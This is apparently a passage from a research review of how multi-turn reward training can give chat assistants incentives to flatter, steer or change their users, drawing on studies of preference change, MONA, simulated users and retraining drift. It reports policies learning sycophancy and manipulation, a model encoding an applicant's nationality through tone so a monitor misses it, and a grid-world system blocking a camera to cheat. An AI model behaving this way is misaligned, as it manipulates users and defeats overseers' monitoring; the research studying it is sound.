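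Han and colleagues separately tested whether labels on single replies can teach a model to choose between two replies to the same prompt. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, threw away one reply from each pair and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A reward model fitted to these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one fitted to the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This shows that single labels can work, but it doesn't establish that they worked for hearts, which are harder to learn from because they are far rarer and may be a response to the whole conversation.

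### What pooling discards

A reward model trained on pooled reactions averages out differences between users that don't show up in the text. Training one shared policy directly on feedback has the same limit, because that policy can't distinguish those users either. The two methods differ when the policy has information that the reward model lacks. Meta's heart model, for example, took at most ten earlier turns as input. An assistant that stores months of conversation might have evidence that a user gives in when it mentions her father. A reward model without access to those months can't give extra reward for exploiting this, but training directly on her reactions could. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if companies train separate add-on weights for each user.

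With paid raters, the policy has even less information about the individual. It normally has none about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception when raters write the prompts themselves, because the prompts reveal something about the rater's character.

A reward model can also miss rare tactics. A tactic found in one message in 10,000 would have appeared about 10,000 times in the 100 million messages behind Meta's hearts. If it raised the heart rate from 0.100% to 0.128%, it would have won about 13 hearts where 10 were expected, a difference too small for any model to learn from. A tactic that won a heart half the time would quickly stand out in either the pooled data or live training. A frozen model would miss it only if earlier assistants never used it or used it too rarely for it to appear in the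 sample. A reward model is therefore best at detecting weak effects of common habits, while live feedback is better at detecting strong effects of new ones.

Both methods miss later regret if they learn from clicks made within minutes. But developers collect a reward model's data before training, so they could wait for people's second thoughts, which a system that updates every few hours can't do. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, can be much harder to model, and when regret depends on fifty replies, it's hard to tell how much any one of them contributed.

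No published experiment seems to have compared training a policy directly on users' reactions with training the same policy on a reward model fitted to those reactions. Williams and colleagues did not make this comparison. A first experiment could use their simulated raters instead of real users. Researchers could draw sparse, random thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from them, train one policy directly on those ratings, fit a reward model to the same ratings to train a second policy, and count how often each policy encourages the susceptible 2%. Until someone does this, the claims that pooling strengthens faint incentives and that it protects people with unusual weaknesses both rest on arithmetic.

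## What changes when the reward covers a whole conversation?

A frozen reward model can still reward a policy for changing the user if the policy talks for several turns and early replies get credit for later scores. The user's next message then reflects how the last reply affected her and becomes part of what the reward model scores. The policy may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on her state, but whether it does depends on the specific probabilities and rewards.

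Suppose the woman with the restaurant gets either a candid reply, which scores 0.50, or a flattering one, which scores 0.45. The second turn scores 0.50, plus another 0.30 if she sounds grateful. She sounds grateful 40% of the time after candour and 80% of the time after flattery. The expected totals are

candid: 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 1.12

flattering: 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 1.19

so training favours flattery. Yet the reward model scores the candid reply higher whenever the two replies answer the same message, and a developer who tested it only on single replies would find nothing wrong with it.

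Candour scores higher than flattery, 0.50 to 0.45, if each reply gets credit only for its own turn. It also scores higher if the developer hides the user's words from the reward model, because that removes the bonus and the totals become 1.00 for candour and 0.95 for flattery. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training to the optimum on the original totals would double the odds of flattery relative to candour, while training with credit limited to each turn would cut those odds by about 39%.

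Flattery lowers the reward by 0.05 at first and raises the chance of gratitude by 40 percentage points, so it increases the total reward once the bonus for gratitude exceeds 0.125. If the difference in gratitude lasted for ten more turns, any bonus above 0.0125 would be enough, and a bias that small would be hard to notice in the scores of single replies.

### How a change in the user reaches the score

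The most direct way for a conversation-level reward to encourage shaping the user is to score what the user writes. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to work with people over several turns, using rewards computed from simulated conversations. Part of the reward came from a language model that judged the whole conversation, including the user's messages, for qualities such as engagement. It may well give a higher rating when the user sounds enthusiastic. Another part measured how well the conversation had achieved the user's goal, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, a check that the user's enthusiasm can't affect.

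A developer could score only the assistant's replies, but the reward model still needs the earlier conversation to assess whether a reply fits, and that conversation shows the user's mood. A reward model that relies too heavily on mood, as Nie and colleagues found Meta's user-signal models did, gives the same reply a higher score after a happy message than after a cross one. Hiding the user's messages only partly helps, because the assistant's next reply can also reveal the user's mood, for example by beginning with "I'm so glad that helped".

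The policy can also gain by steering the user towards topics on which high-scoring replies are easy to write, even if the reward model has no bias about mood. Suppose suggestions for the restaurant's name score 0.80 on average, because there is little in them to object to, while answers about the terms of the loan score 0.50, because mistakes are easy to make. If the first reply ends with an offer to think up names, 70% of users ask for names next, compared with 20% without the offer. The rest ask about the loan. The expected score of the next reply is therefore 0.71 with the offer and 0.56 without it. The user ends up knowing less about her loan, even if the reward model scores every reply accurately.

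The direction in which the policy steers users depends on the reward model's biases. Meta's annotator preference model tended to give low scores in long conversations, many of which were romantic role-play. A policy trained on whole conversations against that model might therefore have learned to steer users away from romance, though a different reward model could have had the opposite effect.

### Why the mood bonus cancels within one history

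In fixed-history training, a bonus for the user's mood does no harm as long as it is the same for every reply. Write the score as

r(h, y) = q(h, y) + b(h)

where q depends on how good the reply is and b is a bonus that depends only on the history. Suppose the user has just thanked the assistant, which adds 0.30 to everything, and the policy samples four replies with q equal to 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. They score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.8, which leaves +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, exactly as it would have without the bonus. The standard deviation is also the same, so the update doesn't change.

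The bonus also cancels when developers fit an annotator preference model, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores. Sparrow, a question-answering dialogue agent that DeepMind described in 2022, used a version of this for more than two replies. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, fitted scores so that the probability of a rater choosing reply i was

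P(i) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

Adding b(h) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^{b(h)}, which leaves the probability unchanged. The raters' choices therefore carry no information about b(h), and the network can learn almost any value for it. Sparrow's developers partly constrained this value by adding a training term that pushed the scores of all replies to a dialogue below zero when raters marked them all as poor.

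A user-signal reward model is different because it predicts how often people react, not which of two replies they prefer. If cheerful users leave more hearts whatever the assistant writes, an accurate model has to predict more hearts for them. Its b(h) is then a real feature of users' behaviour, and more data will only improve the estimate.

Over several turns the cancelling fails for both kinds of reward model. Let h₁ be the first history and h₂ the history after the user has answered. The expected total for a first reply y₁ is

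q(h₁, y₁) + b(h₁) + E[ q(h₂, y₂) + b(h₂) | y₁ ]

Subtracting the average of several such totals removes b(h₁), which all the first replies share. It doesn't remove b(h₂), because each first reply leads to a different h₂. In the restaurant example, b(h₂) averages 0.12 after candour and 0.24 after flattery, and the difference outweighs the 0.05 that flattery loses at the start. With an annotator preference model, the choice between candour and flattery may then depend on b(h₂), which no rater's comparison tested.

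The developer could restore the cancelling by sampling a few alternative replies to the same history at each later turn and subtracting their average score before adding up the total. That would remove b(h₂), along with most of the advantage of steering users towards easy topics, and bring the comparison back to 0.50 against 0.45. But it would also remove the reward for any way the first reply improved the later ones.

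### Whose preferences should the score reflect?

So far the only change in the user has been a passing mood. A long conversation could also change what she wants, and then it isn't obvious which of her preferences the reward should reflect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning has states s, actions a and one reward function. Their model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's actions can change θ as well as s:

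T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where T gives the probability of each next state s′ and cognitive state θ′. Two people, or one person at two times, can now disagree about the value of the same event. The designer has to choose whose evaluation counts at each step, and the model shows what follows from each choice.

One choice is to score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

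Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure counts as −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system gets the most total reward by converting Bob and continuing to show him conspiracy theories.

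Another of their examples reproduces the mood bonus. In a person's original state, leaving her alone is worth 5 and influencing her is worth 0. In the influenced state, the values are 25 and 20, so she prefers being left alone by a margin of 5 in both states. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The influenced state adds 20 to the value of both actions, so the system earns more by acting against a preference she holds throughout.

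A frozen reward model can produce this result because its scores can follow the user's changing preferences even though its weights stay fixed. Suppose people labelled replies in the middle of conversations, according to how they felt at the time, and the text of the conversation reveals those feelings. A network fitted to these labels learns to score replies to a newly converted conspiracy theorist as a conspiracy theorist would. Summing its scores over a conversation then amounts to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this equivalence requires strong assumptions: the text has to identify the person's state, different people have to change in similar ways, and the training data have to cover enough cases. Without these assumptions, the learned reward is a mixture, in proportions nobody chose, of many people's evaluations in many states.

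### Scoring by the user's initial preferences

The obvious remedy is to score the whole conversation by what the user wanted at the start:

Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This objective protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, since the system then never shows him any. But if he starts out as a believer, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, draws him back in, even though by then he would rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

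They also describe a nearly realistic training set-up for a therapy chatbot. The developers fit a reward model to the current preferences of a user called Charlie, freeze it, and use it to train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If Charlie currently approves of some unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot learns to encourage it, even if he would soon have questioned it himself. The frozen model does not reward the chatbot for helping him change his mind, because he would not have approved of that at the start.

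Scoring by initial preferences can also push someone away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it and it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to pursue it. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant does best by making him a poet and keeping him one. But once he is a poet he hates it, and by his new preferences every further step is worth −10. Choosing more extreme numbers would make the outcome arbitrarily bad for the later Derek.

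Derek's case shows that optimizing a reward function that ignores changes in the user can still change the user. It doesn't prove that the initial preferences were the wrong ones to serve, because people do accept years of misery for an ambition, and some are glad of it afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. A system scored by the preferences a person would have developed without it still turns Derek into an unhappy poet. Their most cautious proposal allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case and several others, this rules out any action. A therapist or teacher held to the same standard would often be unable to work, because people go to them to change in ways they can't fully judge beforehand.

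### Longer conversations

The restaurant example suggests that shorter conversations are safer, and Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports this. They consider a predictable world in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching. If the average real-time reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy causes the switch. This is because any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, while the higher reward continues for the rest of the period.

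But a reward that covers a longer period can also capture harms that take time to appear. A system that optimizes only for the next click will use clickbait, but one that also accounts for the reader's later loss of trust may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored recommenders with longer horizons.

One of their constructed examples shows both effects. Influencing the person gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, and the reward falls by one at each step after that. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 at every step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and doing nothing totals 5. Over six steps, influence is ahead by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to fifteen steps. At sixteen, it falls behind by 15 to 16. A developer who trained on five-turn conversations would see no manipulation, but would create it by doubling the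 length as a precaution.

A reward model fitted to immediate approval misses later harms such as lost savings, however long the training conversation is, but it can capture the gratitude a user expresses in the next message. Lengthening a chat model's training conversations therefore seems more likely to add incentives to influence users than to remove them, unless the later scores fall when users have been misled.

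### Two definitions of incentive

Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system scored by initial preferences can have incentives to influence people. Everitt and colleagues, and later Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, proposed using frozen preferences to remove such incentives. Both can be right because they define "incentive" differently.

For Carroll and colleagues, an incentive exists if every optimal policy changes how the person's state develops, compared with a policy that does nothing:

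P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_nothing) for every optimal policy π*

The definition of an instrumental control incentive, by contrast, excludes side effects. If the assistant's encouragement alone determines whether Derek goes on writing, his unhappiness has no effect on the score, so the system has no instrumental control incentive to cause it. But every optimal policy does cause it, so the system has an incentive to cause it under the broader definition.

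Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can also do harm, and they cite the simulated recommender of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt as an example. A developer needs the narrow definition to work out whether closing a particular path would change what the policy learns. The broad one is more useful for deciding whether to release the finished model, because harm to a user matters just as much when it is a side effect.

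The disagreement matters less for a chat model trained on whole conversations. Unlike Derek's feelings in the example, a user's feelings affect what she writes next, which in turn affects the score. Freezing the preferences used to score the conversation doesn't block that causal path. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt would block it, but only if the designer could work out how the conversation would have continued with the user's state unchanged. The restaurant example has a frozen scorer and a user who responds, so there is an incentive to flatter under both definitions.

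### Limiting credit to one turn

The simplest way to break the path is to credit each reply only for its own score. Sparrow was trained this way, which shows that a policy can hold long conversations without earning reward across them. Glaese and colleagues made each training episode a single statement. Sparrow answered a dialogue taken from a store, the reward models scored the answer, and the episode ended. If the answer was valid and scored above a minimum, the lengthened dialogue went back into the store to start a later episode, up to a limit of 12 statements. Sparrow wrote the user's lines as well as its own.

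An early reply could therefore change the dialogue history that a later reply had to answer, but by then the early reply had already received its whole reward. The minimum score also raised the share of stored dialogues that the reward models rated highly. Sparrow therefore practised more on such dialogues, but no reply was rewarded for leading to them.

The cost of this arrangement is that the policy has no reason to do anything that pays off later. Wu and colleagues blame rewards for single replies for a familiar fault in chat models, which tend to answer a vague request at once when they should ask what the person wants. Their alternative scores a reply m by simulating what comes after it:

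MR(m) = E[ R*(conversation so far, m, simulated future turns) ]

R*, the score for the complete conversation, combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and the judge's rating for engagement. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user who gradually revealed a goal. The simulation covered only the next few turns to save computing time.

The researchers compared the resulting models with the original Llama model, prompted to ask questions. The version that continued to learn from fresh simulations raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programming tasks solved from 11.0% to 13.0%. The mathematics conversations also became about 18% shorter. In document editing, scoring future turns gave better results than applying the same measures to the immediate reply alone. The largest gain was in interactivity,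 which rose from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document editing. That score is harder to interpret because a language model assigned it, and training had rewarded a similar judgement. The gains in mathematics and programming are firmer evidence that scoring future turns taught the model something useful. In a study of 201 crowd workers who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the new model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time taken by 10.4%.

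Clarifying questions and flattery both earn reward by changing what the user writes next, since questions draw out information and flattery draws out thanks. A method that blocks every effect of the user's next message on the reward will stop both from earning reward this way. Hiding the user's words from the reward model causes a similar problem, because the model can't tell whether an answer suits the user's circumstances without the user's description of them.

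### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to keep the useful foresight by adding an overseer's estimate of a reply's later usefulness to its one-step credit.

Suppose the assistant in the restaurant example can also ask a clarifying question. The question scores only 0.35 in its own turn, but it raises the value of the assistant's next answer from 0.50 to 0.80. The user is as likely to sound grateful after the question as after candour. If the reward model can't see her words, it can't detect that the second answer is better, and scores it 0.50. The example also assumes an overseer who expects the question to help and adds 0.25 for it, but adds nothing for candour or flattery.

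| What the first reply gets credit for | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns, user's words visible | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Both turns, user's words hidden | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Its own turn only | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Its own turn plus the overseer's estimate | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Training on both turns with the user's words visible rewards both the question and the flattery, while the two middle arrangements discourage both. Only the overseer's estimate distinguishes the question from the flattery, because a person has judged why each reply might help. If the overseer had estimated how pleased the user would be, flattery would again have scored higher than candour.

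Farquhar and colleagues found that replacing the overseer's guess with something more accurate, such as a simulation of what happens next, can undo the benefit. In one of their experiments, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal the nationality indirectly. It described identical finances in a more doubtful tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found nothing. With one-step credit and a simple check on the rewritten text, the model didn't learn to do this.

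They then had a frozen model make the decision after each rewrite and used the outcome as the approval for the rewrite. The first step still got credit only for its own reward, but that reward now depended on the frozen model's response, and the smuggling came back. The reward in CollabLLM has the same structure, with a simulated user in place of the frozen model. Training can rank each reply by a single number and still reward it for its effect on the user, because the number depends on the simulated user's response. A developer who wants the protection of one-step credit therefore has to check how the step's score was calculated.

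Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes also has drawbacks. A person or model has to judge the future value of every kind of reply, and the policy won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Experts at first took a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method would probably never have learned it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think it is still possible to notice and correct most bad behaviour.

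A compromise is to credit each action with rewards from the next few steps and rely on the overseer's approval to account for later effects. In a simple grid world where the system could cheat by blocking a camera, counting rewards from more steps made cheating more common. But when the researchers added noise to the approval, the system needed rewards from more steps to do the task. The better the overseer can predict an action's effects, the less the developer has to rely on later rewards.

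The policy also keeps an incentive to impress the overseer. It can no longer gain reward by putting the user in a good mood for the next turn, but it can still gain reward by making a reply look more useful than it is. For example, a flattering reply to the woman with the restaurant might present the praise as encouragement she needs to plan properly. An overseer who finds this convincing will approve the reply, and the policy will learn to write more replies like it.

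## Does influence learned on simulated users carry over to real ones?

In whole-conversation training, the user is usually another language model, because training with real people is slow and expensive, and a half-trained policy could harm them. The policy therefore earns its reward by influencing a simulated user, for example through flattery. Whether it learns to influence real people depends on how closely the simulated user's responses match theirs, and on which of those responses affect the reward.

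### Training against a frozen user

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta (2026) built their own simulated user because ordinary chat models are too cooperative to play one well. The same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of a set of customer-service tasks with real people, but 82–84% when leading chat models played the customers.

Their simulated user first learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. It then learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. They used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. At each turn it writes a thought, which is hidden from the policy, and then a message.

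Phan and colleagues then froze the simulated user and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk with it for up to 16 turns. The model held eight conversations for each task, and GRPO compared their rewards. Each reply was credited with its own reward and later ones, multiplied by 0.8 for each turn of delay, so a reward four turns later counted for 41% of its value. They used no drift penalty. Although the simulated user was frozen, its next thought and message still depended on what the model had just written, so an early reply could earn reward by changing the simulated user.

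In a second version, another model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. Training strengthens the words in the reply that become more likely when a copy of the policy is given the note. At the published setting, a word gets a weight of 0.97 if the note makes it twice as likely, 0.5 if the note has no effect on it and 0.03 if the note makes it half as likely. The simulated user's reactions can therefore influence training even when the task reward ignores them, although this part of the training has a small overall weight. The effect of this part on real users would depend on whether the notes recommend meeting a user's needs or managing her feelings.

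### Which rewards pay for changing the user

The policy's tasks came from *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of environments for training models to work with users. One environment uses customer-service tasks with rules that decide whether the agent succeeded. As in Reflection's tool tasks, changing the customer earns the agent reward only when it helps with the task, for example if a calmer customer is more likely to find her order number.

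Another of the five training environments, PersuadeGym, directly rewards the policy for changing the user's mind. The simulated user begins with a strong opinion on a controversial statement. The reward is the number of levels the user's stance moves towards disagreement, divided by six, the largest possible change. With a discount of 0.8, a first reply that doesn't move the stance but prepares a two-level shift on the next turn gets a credit of 0.27. Phan and colleagues call the reward in both environments "task reward", so the term doesn't show whether a policy is rewarded for changing its user.

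*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project, based the reward on the simulated user's feelings. DeepSeek-V3, a large chat model, played users who each had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply it updated an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score divided by 100 became the reward for the conversation. The researchers call this reward verifiable because the score follows from set reasoning steps. The score describes the simulated user's state, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing that state.

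Their small Qwen model raised its average score from 13.3 to 79.2. It offered much more praise and empathy, while advice remained rare. Distressed people often want comfort, so a policy that learns to provide it may be working as intended. However, their category of "deep empathy" includes the assistant talking about itself in a way that agrees with the user's view, which could be sycophancy. If comfort and sycophancy both make the simulated user feel better, the emotion score can't be used to tell them apart. The 79.2 also came from the same kind of simulated users as those used in training.

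Many developers use a judge model instead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to rate each complete conversation from 0 to 10. The judges, unlike the policy, knew the simulated user's goal, which should help them notice when she is pleased but has not achieved it. But they also read her messages, so her enthusiasm could still raise the rating.

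Suppose a simulated version of the woman with the restaurant is applying for a loan, and a reassuring reply raises her emotion score from 40 to 70 but doesn't change her 60% chance of completing the form correctly. A reward for a correct form averages 0.60 either way, while a reward for her final emotion rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The reply's effect on a judge's rating could be anywhere between these two, depending on how much the judge relies on her tone.

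### People compared with simulations of themselves

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simulation reproduces particular people. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chat models two years earlier. Each participant talked with four models, without knowing which was which, about a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Two of the models had been fine-tuned on the earlier ratings. The researchers then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant, using the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how they wanted an AI to behave.

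The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the human participants did. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences, picking the participant's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users also favoured whichever model came first, ranking it best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%.

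Simulated users were more sycophantic towards the assistant than people were, averaging 3.41 on a ten-point scale compared with 1.18. The gap appeared as soon as the simulated users had a reply to agree with. They also scored higher on relationship-seeking (treating the assistant as a friend), averaging 4.43 compared with 2.22.

In conversations with at least three user messages, Kirk and colleagues then tested whether one side's behaviour predicted the other's next turn, after allowing for the other's earlier behaviour.

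| Effect on the next turn | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Model's sycophancy on the user's | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| User's sycophancy on the model's | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Model's relationship-seeking on the user's | 0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| User's relationship-seeking on the model's | 0.139 | −0.084 |

In conversations with people, the model and the user each became more sycophantic after the other did. With simulated users, the models became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Even with people, the feedback was weak. If the coefficients are in points on the ten-point scale, one extra point of sycophancy from the model predicts 0.057 more from the user, which in turn predicts only about 0.009 more from the model on its next turn. People's messages almost always got the lowest possible score, which left little variation to measure. A language model assigned all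 the scores. The coefficients may not be causal, because nobody randomised how sycophantic each turn was.

The contrast between 0.151 and −0.084 concerns how the models responded to users, which affects the conversations a policy would practise on. An incentive to shape the user depends instead on how users respond to the model. Simulated users matched real ones in their response to sycophancy, but they didn't respond in kind to relationship-seeking as real users did.

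### What a policy could learn from the wrong user

A policy trained to win the approval of these simulated users would probably become more sycophantic but not more relationship-seeking, although real people favored both. Each extra point of sycophancy increased a model's odds of being ranked first by about 18%, with no significant difference between people and simulated users. An extra point of relationship-seeking raised the odds by 12% among people but lowered them by about 4% among simulated users. Kirk and colleagues didn't train such a policy, and they note that more advanced simulated users may behave differently from GPT-4o with a profile.

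A simulated user that is too agreeable can also hide the benefit of flattery. In the restaurant example, flattery won because the extra gratitude outweighed the 0.05 it lost on the first turn. If the simulated user sounds grateful 90% of the time after candour and 95% after flattery, the same bonus for gratitude adds only 0.015. That is less than the 0.05 loss, so training favours candour, and the released policy is candid only because the simulation was inaccurate.

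The opposite mistake is to learn tactics that work on only one simulated user. Phan and colleagues report a small test of this for persuasion. In PersuadeGym, the user was played by Ditto-8B, a simulated user that wasn't used in training. The untrained policy scored 50.4, the policy trained against GPT-5.5 scored 42.5, and the one trained against MIMESIS scored 63.5. Training against GPT-5.5 seems to have made the policy worse at persuading this new user, whereas what the other policy learned from MIMESIS carried over.

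This comparison covers one environment and one simulated user, and the policies also trained on four other kinds of task, which could have affected their persuasiveness. MIMESIS and Ditto-8B were both built to imitate people and may share mistakes. Still, the comparison shows that a policy trained on one frozen simulated user can learn persuasive habits that work on another.

Making the simulated user harder to please doesn't necessarily help. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a more reserved version that accepted the model's approach 33.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the original. Their best type of model scored 59.6 with reserved users after training on the easier ones, but 44.7 after training on the reserved ones. They suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

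A simulated user could also write realistic messages and still be much easier or harder to persuade than the person it imitates. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user to write messages that a judge model couldn't distinguish from a real user's. Human judges who saw a real chat message beside a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 57% of the time. But each judgement concerned a single message in a stored conversation, so the result doesn't show whether the simulated user is as easy to persuade as the real one.

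A more relevant test is whether simulated users make the same decisions as real people. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied sales conversations in which the merchant wants the user to leave contact details. Real users did so 51.24% of the time, while general chat models playing users did so between 5.8% and 79.7% of the time, depending on the model. These errors would affect how much a policy could learn. If each of eight conversations had the same chance of success, all eight would end the same way 62% of the time at the lowest simulated rate, 16% at the highest, and less than 1% at the real rate. When all eight end the same way, GRPO has no difference in outcome to learn from.

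Chen and colleagues trained their own simulated user to reproduce both the final decision and how the user's interest developed. They tested it with an assistant that follows a standard procedure and varies little in its replies. Such an assistant presumably seldom uses flattery or false urgency, so agreement with real decisions in this test is weak evidence that the simulated user would react to those tactics as people do. If reinforcement learning led a policy to use them, the policy would be learning from simulated reactions that may not match real ones.

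### Tests on real people

Suh and colleagues came closest to testing transfer directly. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a chat model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models. In the main human test, 283 people worked on writing tasks for at least five turns, each time choosing the better of two assistants' replies shown side by side.

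Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained on role-play. Some of what the assistant learned from the more realistic, fine-tuned user therefore carried over to real people, but most of what it learned from role-play did not.

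However, Wu and colleagues also trained their assistant with a role-playing model, and it left real crowd workers more satisfied. The difference might be due to their larger starting model or to their reward, which included success at the task.

These experiments measured whether people liked the assistant or worked well with it. A policy could improve on both measures by writing clearer drafts, without changing anyone's beliefs or making anyone depend on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues measured manipulation only on simulated users. Wen and colleagues found that their policies misled real readers, but they hadn't trained those policies on simulated users. No published study appears to have trained a policy on simulated users and then measured its effect on real people's beliefs, reliance or mood.

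An experiment could settle this by training three policies from the same starting model. The first would get a frozen reward model's score for each reply, with no credit for later turns. The second would use the same reward model in conversations with a simulated user, and each reply would get credit for all later scores. The third would get the simulated user's final emotion score. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to the policies and restrict conversations to low-stakes topics. They would measure volunteers' beliefs about questions with known answers, their mood, and how often they followed a wrong suggestion when paid to be right. They would do this before the conversations, immediately afterwards and a month later, and would repeat the immediate measurements on simulated users.

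The whole experiment would need nearly 1,200 people, about 390 per policy, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two policies with a two-sided 5% test. If the second policy changed simulated users more than the first but had the same effect on people, the extra influence would not have carried over. If it also changed people more, whole-conversation training would have taught it to influence them, even though it had never talked to a person during that training. Repeating the experiment with two kinds of simulated user, one role-playing and one fitted to human conversations, would show whether more realistic simulated users make this transfer stronger.

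## What happens when the reward model is retrained on users the model has already influenced?

A reward model stays frozen only until developers fit the next one. Suppose a company releases the assistant from the restaurant example and collects conversations for three months. Some users get into the habit of asking it for reassurance before every decision, which changes what they write and which replies they approve of. The company stores a sample of these conversations, fits a new reward model to the users' reactions, and trains the next policy with the sample and the new reward model. The old policy has therefore influenced both the conversations and the reward model used to train the new one.

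For round k, let D_k be the stored histories, r_k the frozen reward model and J_k the average score that fixed-history training maximises. Releasing the resulting policy, π_k, changes users, so D_{k+1} and r_{k+1} both depend on π_k. Maximising the two-round total, J_k + J_{k+1}, would give π_k credit for its effect on J_{k+1}. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because round k ends before D_{k+1} exists. Suppose a candid style scores 1.2 now and leads to an average of 1.2 in the next round, while a flattering style scores 1.0 now and leads to 1.6. Flattery has the higher two-round total, 2.6 against 2.4, but training in round k favours candour because it compares only the current scores, 1.2 and 1.0.

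The policy therefore has no incentive to shape users for the next round of training. Its influence can still build up through drift, when the reward model is retrained on users whom earlier rounds have changed, and through selection, when the company keeps the versions that do best with users.

### Drift without an incentive

The example of one susceptible user in five shows how drift can work over several rounds. Approval rates are the same as before, with plain replies at 55% for everyone, and the text contains no sign of who is susceptible. Two further assumptions are that the first policy starts out flattering half the time and that, after each release, 8% of the users who aren't yet susceptible become so. In the table, β = 1, the scores are log-odds of approval, and each policy is trained to the optimum and then used as the reference for the next.

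| Round | Susceptible users | Approval of flattery | Flattering replies after training | Flattering replies if users never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 26% | 53% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 32% | 56% | 44% | 35% |
| 4 | 38% | 59% | 48% | 31% |
| 5 | 43% | 61% | 55% | 27% |

Flattery declines for two rounds, which would reassure a developer watching the trend. But the policy still flatters often enough to change users, and from the third round the new labels favour flattery. This happens even though no policy ever earned reward for making a user susceptible. The 8% figure is invented, and the reversal would not happen if as many users recovered as became susceptible.

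The last column also gives the result of keeping the first reward model for all five rounds, so in this case retraining causes the harm. In other cases, a developer might retrain to undo lock-in, where a system holds people to the preferences they had at the start. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this would always work, because someone who has been influenced may express the new preference when asked again. For example, once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, his labels will favour conspiracy theories in every later round.

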